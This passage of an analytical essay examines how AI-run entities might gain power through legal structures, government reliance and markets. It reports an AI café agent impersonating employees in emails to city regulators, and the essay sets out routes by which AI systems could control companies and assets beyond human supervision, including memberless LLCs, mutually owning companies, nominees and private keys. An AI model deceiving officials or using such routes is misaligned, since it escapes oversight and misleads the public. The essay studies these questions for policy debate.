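But control of a key is not ownership. The United Kingdom's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that digital assets can be property, but did not make software capable of owning them. If a thief copied the key and emptied the wallet, the program could not sue. A court deciding who owned the coins would look for a person, most likely whoever set up the program or supplied the money.

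Software can form contracts in a similarly limited sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew its terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs, not the programs.

An AI system that could not own property or make contracts itself might use a human nominee. She would open the bank account, sign the lease and hold title to the property on the system's instructions. Everything would legally be hers. If she kept the money, the system could not take her to court, because only a person can be the principal an agent has to obey. It would have to use practical means to keep her cooperating, such as paying her monthly. A government could easily find and punish the nominee, but the system might hire another.

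### Companies with human owners

Most AI-run entities would probably begin as ordinary companies with human owners. The state gives a company legal personality, and usually limited liability, by registering it. The AI system would control the company in practice but not in law, because the directors would do whatever it recommended or would have given it the passwords. Those directors would still be listed on the register and legally responsible for decisions they no longer made.

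Some company laws require human directors. Every British company needs at least one, and in Delaware all directors must be human. But Delaware lets a company's founding document give the board's powers to someone else, and a limited liability company (LLC) there doesn't need a board.

### Bayern's company without members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could control an LLC that had no human owners. An LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps.

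1. A human founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company must act as a particular program decides.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue if it has no members.
4. The founder withdraws.

The third step is difficult because, under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The Act also lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change. The 90-day rule is not on that list, so Bayern concludes that the founder can exclude it in advance.

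If he is right, the company can last indefinitely as a legal person with nobody in it. The program would not be a person, but it could use the company's rights as if they were its own. According to LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), these rights include owning property, making contracts, having a lawyer, speaking freely and spending money on political campaigns. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. The program could have the company set up further companies and put other programs in charge of them.

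In this arrangement, the state issues one document to a company that had a human member when it registered. No official ever decides that a program should control the company.

The main objection is that LLC law assumes throughout that a company has members. The uniform Act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a court might hold that the agreement lapses when the last member leaves. The 90-day period is also obviously meant to give the heirs of a sole member who has died time to bring in a new one. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, is among those who doubt Bayern's reading. Bayern's argument rests on the wording of statutes rather than a decided case, and a legislature could defeat it by adding the 90-day rule to the list.

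A founder could try to avoid this dispute by setting up two LLCs that own each other. Each would always have a member, although no human would own either. A judge might look past the companies to the people behind them, as the Ohio judges did with Standard Oil, but the only person involved would be the founder, who would already have left.

Even a valid memberless company would need some human help. American states require an LLC to keep an agent with a local address who can receive legal papers, and banks have to identify the people behind a corporate customer. A government could therefore start an investigation with the agent or the bank. But the agent may be a firm that represents thousands of companies and knows nothing about what they do.

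### Organisations run by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. People who hold its tokens usually vote on proposals, and the programs carry out the result. A DAO would be an AI-run entity if AI systems held most of the votes or if its programs let an AI system decide how to spend the money.

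A DAO can operate without registering anywhere, but its human members may then be personally liable for its debts, because American courts have treated some unregistered DAOs as partnerships. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021, which gives their members limited liability.

| Route | What the state has issued | What exists only in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Company with human owners | Legal personality, usually with limited liability | The AI system's control over decisions |
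| Company without members | The same, if Bayern is right | The program's ability to carry on with nobody to supervise it |
| Registered DAO | The same | Who or what controls the votes |
| Unregistered DAO | Nothing | Control of the shared funds through code |
| Human nominee | Nothing new, since the nominee uses her own rights | The AI system's influence over her |
| Digital assets alone | Nothing | Control of the private keys |

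An AI system could trade on a small scale without any state document. It would struggle to grow into anything like the freight and payments firm described earlier, because a hospital is unlikely to sign a ten-year contract with a supplier it cannot sue. The largest AI-run entities would therefore probably hold at least one grant, their incorporation, even if nobody had granted them power over their customers.

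### Competition to register companies

A government that registers a company often cannot tell whether a human controls it. LoPucki, a law professor, argues that algorithms could lawfully have sole control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries, not only American LLCs. Most American states also register companies without requiring the owners' names. In 2021 Congress passed an Act requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

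LoPucki blames governments' competition for company registrations. In 1993 Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called this competition the "genius of American corporate law" because it makes states respond to what investors want. Its defenders assume that the choice of state affects only relations among a company's shareholders, directors and officers, who all joined voluntarily. LoPucki replies that the chosen state's law also determines who can use a company and what the public can learn about it. He argues that companies that can choose their regulator will choose one that hardly regulates them. A state that banned algorithmic control of companies would lose them to other states, so the ban would achieve nothing.

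Standard Oil's move from Ohio to New Jersey supports this argument, but LoPucki goes too far when he concludes that it is "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control. A country with a large market could refuse to let a foreign company hold a licence or open a bank account until the company named a human controller. Some companies would leave, but those that needed the country's customers would have a strong reason to comply.

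LoPucki also expects AI-run entities to prosper first in crime, where having no body to arrest is an advantage. He imagines one that matches assassins with customers and hides behind an anonymous LLC. The freight and payments firm, by contrast, would operate openly to win its customers' trust, so a government could easily find it but might not dare to close it.

### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government is openly competing to register AI-run companies. President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill for a new companies law on 29 May 2026 and defended it in the *Financial Times* in June. A spokesperson told CNA that the aim was to make Argentina "an attractive jurisdiction for the establishment of automated companies", but that no company or promise of investment was yet connected with the bill.

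Milei says the new companies could have human shareholders but would not need them. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes human shareholders as optional. However, under Article 1 of the government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), a company exists when "one or more persons" agree to contribute to it. A legal person such as another company could presumably be one of these persons, so an automated company might have no human shareholder, but on this wording it would need a shareholder of some kind.

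The bill defines an automated company as one that carries out its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. According to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*, the company would have to declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The definition concerns staff, so a company could meet it and still have a human board.

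Accounts differ on whether the bill's original text required human administrators. Corporate lawyers told CNA in July that it did, and that administrators who used AI to make decisions would still have to supervise the results. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the bill as allowing AI agents to sit on the board. Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026) reports that in August Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, announced amendments to state that human beings have final responsibility. The amendments suggest that the original text was unclear.

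The requirements for DAOs are more definite. According to Stanciuc, a DAO would need a human promoter at formation, with unlimited liability for its obligations, and a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators that the law would admit only DAOs whose beneficial owners were willing to identify themselves. The government's spokesperson told CNA that anonymous DAOs could continue outside the new regime but would not get its legal benefits.

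The bill takes its idea from an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. His version included supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee that shared liability, and an off switch. The bill does not specify any of these, according to Pessarini, and the AI specialist Maximiliano Firtman called the bill "un delirio" (madness). El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that it would also stop the registries from issuing rules that restrict what the law allows. The state would be granting a new status while giving up some of its freedom to attach conditions.

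Congress has not passed the bill. The government revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026), but by late September the bill was on hold. Milei did not include it among the eleven items on the agenda for the special session of 1–31 December (Infobae, *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias*, 2026). Congress can consider only those items during the session, so the bill cannot become law before 2027 unless Milei adds it.

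The government has made some of the bill's smaller changes without Congress. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026) describes a resolution under which the national companies registry now lets a company combine unrelated businesses and accept cryptoassets as capital. But El Cronista notes that Argentine law still does not provide for a company without persons, whether human beings or legal persons with human representatives.

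### American laws against AI personality

Some American states, however, have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather. These lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and animals as about AI.

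None of these laws clearly stops Bayern's method. The program in his example controls an LLC, which is already a legal person, so a Utah court that enforced the LLC's contract would be recognising the company rather than the program as a person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, addresses control more directly. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it by then. Even if it became law, a human director could still approve whatever an AI system recommended, and a company could still register in another state, whose law would normally govern who may manage it.

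A ban on legal personality also doesn't affect the assets that AI systems control without it. The statutes in Utah and Idaho, for example, don't prevent an AI system from using a private key to transfer cryptocurrency. A government that gave AI-run organisations no way to register might have fewer of them, but it would also know less about those that operated anyway.

### Does legal status make power easier to take back?

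Milei argued that legal status makes AI-run firms easier to control, because a state can tax, sanction and close a company it recognises. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that it would open finance and politics to entities that punishment does not deter.

Milei's argument is strongest on identification. A company with "Automatizada" in its name and a human representative on file is easier to find than a program with a private key. If most AI-run companies registered this way, the government would know roughly how many there were and what businesses they had declared. It might not know which AI system ran each company, or whether one system ran hundreds of them.

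Registration also gives the state a legal ground for action, though a modest one, because dissolving a company does not end its customers' dependence.

Registration does little to set a date by which a company must renew its status. In his *Financial Times* article, Milei compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company on 20 March 1602, which he credited with giving the world the limited liability company. The Dutch company's charter gave it a monopoly and the power to make treaties and wage war, but only for 21 years at a time. An automated company would receive no such powers, but it also would not have to ask the legislature every two decades to keep its status.

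Harari's warning about politics has some basis in American law. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies may spend money on election campaigns, so a program that controlled a company could spend the company's money on them. An AI-run company might gain political influence, as the East India Company did, before any government decided it was too powerful.

Even if punishment does not deter AI systems, states might still be able to take power back from them. A court can dissolve a company whether or not the threat of dissolution deters the AI system that runs it. But a government that could not deter misconduct would have to keep discovering it and acting after it had happened.

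Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think the right kind of legal status could make deterrence work. They begin with the problem of identifying which AI system did something. In their example, a householder lets an AI system speed up her internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the routing.

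Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two tasks the law would face. The first, which they call thin identity, is to connect each act to a human who could have prevented the harm. The second, thick identity, is to sort AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the system that caused the harm.

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate unique to the company. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Without the certificate, an AI system could not bind the company or dispose of its assets.

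The certificate would deal with thin identity, because every valid act could be traced to the owners. The argument about thick identity depends on incentives. AI systems need money, energy and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold these resources. Its manager would therefore have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste or steal the assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act like single agents and to obey the law when a fine would take resources they need.

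This is a theoretical argument about a kind of company that does not yet exist, and part of it depends on competition. A badly organised A-corp would fail only if its customers could switch to a competitor. The freight and payments firm's customers could not, so the firm might survive for years even if its AI systems disagreed about its purpose.

The dispute with LoPucki and Harari is largely about where AI systems would keep their resources. LoPucki considers algorithmic entities "impossible to punish" because they need not fear death and can copy themselves. Arbel and his co-authors argue that punishment can work without fear, as long as an AI system has goals that losing money or computing power would set back. They are right about a system that keeps everything in an A-corp, but a system with bitcoin under a private key and copies of itself in another country would have much less to lose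 from a fine.

Of the proposals so far, the A-corp would best help a state know who holds power, because it requires human owners and a record of who authorised each act. It could also provide a more useful legal ground than ordinary registration. If a registry could cancel an A-corp's certificate, it could stop the A-corp from making new contracts without having to sell its property first. The certificate might also have a fixed term, as the old charters did. Website certificates already expire unless renewed, and a legislature could require the same for A-corps and make renewal depend on an inspection.

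These advantages depend on AI systems having no easier way to trade. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. But a mandate in one country would face the difficulty LoPucki describes, because owners who disliked the certificate could register their company in a country that did not require one.

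## Would governments delegate public powers to AI-run entities?

Governments already use AI systems and other software in public decisions, but the legal authority to decide almost always stays with an official or an agency. An AI-run contractor would therefore probably hold little formally delegated power. It could still greatly influence public decisions, because officials can come to depend on advice they are free to reject.

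### Delegation, contract and reliance

Suppose a customs service wants the freight and payments firm described earlier to help choose which shipping containers to open. The legislature could make a legal delegation by passing an Act that lets the firm order inspections and requires importers to obey. Or the customs service could contract for a service, paying the firm for a daily list of suspicious containers while its own officers decide which to open. If 20,000 containers arrive each day and the officers approve the list every morning without checking it, they also rely on the firm in practice, although no law or contract requires them to.

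| Arrangement | Who legally decides | What a government can withdraw | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal delegation | The firm | The firm's authority over importers | The legislature, or the agency if the Act allows |
| Service contract | The customs service | Payment, data and access to its systems | Either side, on the contract's terms |
| Practical reliance | The customs officers | Their approval of the list | The officers or their superiors, without a new law |

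Ending the reliance takes no legal act at all, but the officers would need another way to choose among 20,000 containers.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI-generated avatar called Diella to parliament as the minister for public procurement. Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders.

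The legal basis for Diella's appointment as a minister is weak. The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Under the constitution, a minister must be someone who could sit in parliament, which software cannot. *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, in McGill International Review, reports that the opposition called the appointment "unconstitutional", but also that the government will not hand procurement over to Diella alone.

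Diella's practical role also seems small so far. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated announcement from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, so AI was apparently not yet in use there. By mid-November 2026, Diella had presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama had also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

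Diella is not an AI-run entity, because it owns no property, has no contract with the state and runs no organisation. Rama could switch it off without revoking anything. If Diella gains influence over tenders, much of that influence will belong to the people who build and configure it. The agency that created Diella is under investigation for rigged tenders, according to reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, relayed by 24 Orë in *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*.

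### Software in administrative decisions

Some countries let software decide individual cases but attribute the decisions to a public office. In Australia, the head of the social security department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the department head's own. Since 2017, German authorities have been able to issue fully automated decisions, but only where legislation allows it and the case leaves no room for discretion. The programs hold no authority in either country, so the state has none to take back from them.

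A government's right to stop using a program does little good until someone notices the program's mistakes. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these decisions and found that 93 per cent involved no fraud. The agency could have stopped the automated decisions at any time. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was much simpler than current AI systems, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

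A scheme in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, comes closer to using an AI-run contractor. In January 2026 Medicare began using private companies in six states to review requests for certain treatments with the help of AI. Each company earns a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for unnecessary treatment. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. Medicare can end these arrangements before the trial is due to finish in 2031. But if the clinicians hardly ever disagreed with the software, the company that adjusted it would have a large say in who gets treatment.

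### What American law allows

The American Constitution would probably prevent Congress from giving an AI-run company the final say over rules that bind other people, but it would probably allow an agency to accept nearly everything the company recommended.

The leading case on delegation to private bodies is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Under a 1935 Act, the largest coal producers and a majority of miners could agree on working hours and wages, which then bound every other producer, including those who had voted against them. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". It objected that the power went to private persons, whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors, rather than to presumably disinterested officials.

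Congress then rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers now worked under the commission.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the same distinction to a subsidy for telephone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects the money from telecommunications companies. Every quarter, a private non-profit company estimates how much the programme will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the rate that telecommunications companies pay. If the FCC does nothing for fourteen days, the figures count as approved. The challengers argued that the private company was really setting the rate. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the company only advised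 the FCC, which could change the figures.

An AI-run contractor could easily fit this model. It would send its recommendations to an agency, which could change them but might seldom do so. A challenger could reply that the FCC's staff can check a budget forecast, whereas nobody may be able to check an AI system's ranking of a million applications. A court might decide that an official who cannot understand a recommendation has not really decided anything, but the courts did not go that far in the coal cases or the FCC case.

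Other rules are stricter. US federal agencies may not hire contractors for "inherently governmental" work, which includes awarding contracts, so they could not hire a company to do what Rama said Diella would do. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to delegate their decisions to outside bodies.

The private-delegation cases would not apply if an agency ran the AI system itself, because the agency would not have given power to anyone outside the government. Opponents would need a different argument, perhaps that the Constitution allows only properly appointed officers to exercise significant public authority.

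### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government contract resembles a charter in that it names a holder, sets out written terms and usually has an end date. Two recent disputes, both with companies run by people, give some idea of how much these features help a government that wants to withdraw.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Claude became the first AI model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

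The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model. Instead, on 3 March 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using a 2018 Act rather than the contract as the source of the Pentagon's powers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in its work.

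Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a parallel designation under another Act, which covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out.

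On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. That Act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling covers only Defense Department work.

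Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

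The ban on Claude was hard to carry out. One contractor's chief executive told Military Times, in *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The developers of Maven, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, had built workflows in it with Anthropic's coding tool. Sources also said that the military was still using Claude in the conflict with Iran. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* describes an internal memo that allowed exemptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists".

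But by September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work to other systems by October, about seven months after the designation, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon could do this because other companies sold models that could do much of the same work, even if some users thought them worse.

The contract identified the supplier and made clear what the two sides disagreed about, but it helped the Pentagon less than a charter helped Parliament. The East India Company's charters limited the Company, whereas the disputed contract terms limited what the government could do with Claude, so Anthropic could defend its position by pointing to conditions it had set itself.

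If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government would have considerable power over an AI-run contractor. Officials would only need to find a risk that the contractor might restrict or alter what its product does. They would not have to prove that the AI system meant harm, which could be very difficult to do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that a tool for dealing with hostile suppliers could now be applied to domestic companies whose restrictions the government dislikes.

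Seventeen former national security officials object to this power in a brief that MeriTalk describes in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination. They argue that he decided first and found reasons later, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Their objection is a good reason to tighten the procedures, but it also suggests that the American government has strong legal means to cut off a supplier, at least for its own purchases. The government could not use the 2018 Act to make private hospitals and banks stop using an AI-run firm.

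### SpaceX and the American government

The American government had much less leverage in its dispute with SpaceX. In 2025 the company launched 94 per cent of the mass that the United States put into orbit, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026). NASA had tried to keep several suppliers in the market. But SpaceX's reusable rockets became cheaper the more often they flew, and SpaceX kept them flying by launching its own Starlink satellites, which accounted for 72 per cent of its launches that year.

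In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts during a public quarrel with Elon Musk. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew that threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and concluded that the military and NASA could not do without most of them.

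Neither side carried out its threat. By September 2026 relations had improved enough that Hegseth chose Musk to co-lead a Pentagon project on future military technology, as IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports.

SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, and a president who wanted to hurt the company could try to have regulators withdraw them. But that would also ground the rockets that carry the government's own satellites and astronauts. Terzi and Marcuzzi (2026), in *SpaceX Is the New East India Company*, conclude that Washington depended on someone it "could court but not command". This goes a little too far, because Musk backed down too, and SpaceX earns a great deal from government work. Each side could seriously damage the other, so both had a reason to stop.

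Ukraine could do little when Musk declined to enable Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022, because it had no authority over SpaceX's licences and its forces had no comparable network to use. The following year, the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine. The American government could enforce the contract's terms, but Ukraine still had to rely on it to do so.

### A modern charter in Honduras

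In 2013, Honduras passed a law to give private bodies governing powers in special zones, known as ZEDEs, with their own regulations, taxes and courts. An American-backed company, Honduras Próspera Inc., used the law to set up Próspera, a private "startup city" with its own charter on the island of Roatán. The law made arbitration compulsory for disputes about contracts and property, and Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* notes that this applied even if the parties' contract did not mention it.

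Congress repealed the law in 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional. Businesses in the zones still operate, but without the legal regime that attracted them. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports the company's own figures of about 600 businesses and 3,500 jobs at the project's height.

The company is seeking compensation at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) put the claim at about $10.7 billion in June. La Prensa wrote in October that a defeat could cost Honduras about $1.63 billion, and neither article explains the difference.

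Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, argues that the 2013 law promised a transition of at least ten years and that investment treaties protect existing investors for fifty years. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, replies that the Supreme Court can annul a law from the day it took effect. He adds that nobody has taken the investors' property, so they will have to prove what they lost. But he accepts that they have grounds for a claim, since they invested while the law was in force.

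Honduras also withdrew in August 2024 from ICSID, the forum that will decide the claim, but this did not stop the pending cases, according to La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi*. A new president signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, and the country's return took effect that August.

Honduras therefore ended Próspera's legal powers without knowing what this would cost. Like the East India Company's directors, the investors could argue that the state had broken a promise it made in the grant. The owners of an AI-run company might make a similar claim if a treaty protected their investment, and a government that feared having to pay a large award might leave the company's powers in place.

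### When a legal right to withdraw is not enough

A government can use its right to withdraw only if it can manage without the service, or keep the old system running, until a replacement is ready. Pentagon staff went on using Claude for months while they prepared other systems. In court, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, so Anthropic probably could not have disabled it during the changeover. NASA was in a weaker position because it buys flights to the space station from SpaceX, which owns and operates the spacecraft.

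The freight and payments firm would be more like SpaceX if it kept its AI systems on its own computers and sold only the results. A finance ministry could lawfully end its contract and find the next day that nobody was clearing its payments. If the ministry had a working copy of the software and staff who could run it, the firm's refusal to cooperate would matter much less. The ministry would still need updates and repairs, but it would have time to look for another supplier.

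Staff matter even where the government owns the system. In the customs example, officers who had approved the firm's list for ten years might no longer know how to choose containers themselves, and new recruits might never have learned. The service could withdraw its approval at any time, but inspections would get worse until it had trained people again. Ministers would immediately face delays and missed contraband, while the benefits of independence might come only after they had left office.

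The threat to withdraw is also weaker if the holder does not need the government's business. SpaceX had a lot to lose from a break with Washington, but an AI-run firm that earned most of its income from private customers could lose every government contract and keep most of its power, including over the banks and ports that the government depends on.

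## Can AI systems gain power through markets and influence alone?

Standard Oil dominated an industry without being granted sovereign power, and an AI-run firm might do the same. But AI-run businesses have barely started. They have made real sales in small shops, often at a loss, while people supplied the money, owned the assets and did the physical work. Experiments show that AI systems can be very persuasive, but none is known to have gained lasting authority through persuasion.

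### From earning to power

The table lists the steps by which the freight and payments firm described earlier would gain power, and shows how far real AI-run businesses have got with each.

| Step | The freight and payments firm | AI-run businesses so far |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Ports, banks and hospitals pay for its services | Real sales in small shops, with mixed results |
| Retained assets | It keeps its profits instead of paying them out | Budgets that people supplied and still own |
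| Further capacity | It buys computing power, hires people and takes over rivals | Some hiring and buying with a sponsor's money |
| Dependence | Customers close the departments that did the work | Monopolies and cartels in simulations only |
| Influence on rules | Officials consult it before they change the law | Persuasion in experiments, but no known change to a rule |

A firm can reach the fourth step without making a profit. Investors may cover years of losses while the firm undercuts its rivals, and by the time it raises prices, its customers may have no alternative. But the owners can stop the process early by taking the profits themselves or replacing the AI system.

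### Shops with real money

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, acted as the wholesaler and sent people to restock the fridge.

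The shop lost money. Claudius did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but offered them again within days. Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would prevent many of these mistakes.

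A second phase later in 2025 partly confirmed this. Claudius now ran on newer models, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. It opened shops in New York and London, and Anthropic reported in December that weeks with losses had largely disappeared. Anthropic also installed a second AI agent as chief executive, which was less useful. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

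The improvement came partly because customers had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked each purchase before Claudius could make it. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

The same system did much worse with less friendly customers, when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try to exploit it in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined.

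Andon Labs opened a full-size shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, though the founders thought this unlikely.

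The founders were right. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna had calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to the Ukrainian site Bzh.life, citing Bloomberg. When an IEEE Spectrum journalist spoke to a clerk about an hour into the clerk's shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

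The extent of Luna's control over the shop is also doubtful. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that its AI agents run businesses without a single human decision-maker, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. But Stan's account of Luna's first dismissal suggests otherwise. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. People then reviewed and carried out the decision. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist.

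Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in sales, before costs, in two weeks. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Though minor, this incident shows that an AI agent may deceive officials in the course of ordinary business.

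These results may soon be out of date. In August, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than the best current models, and Andon Labs has said it will switch to better ones as they appear. In September, the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, telephone and banking. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list. If many people use it, it should provide much better evidence about which businesses AI agents can run at a profit.

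### Simulated businesses

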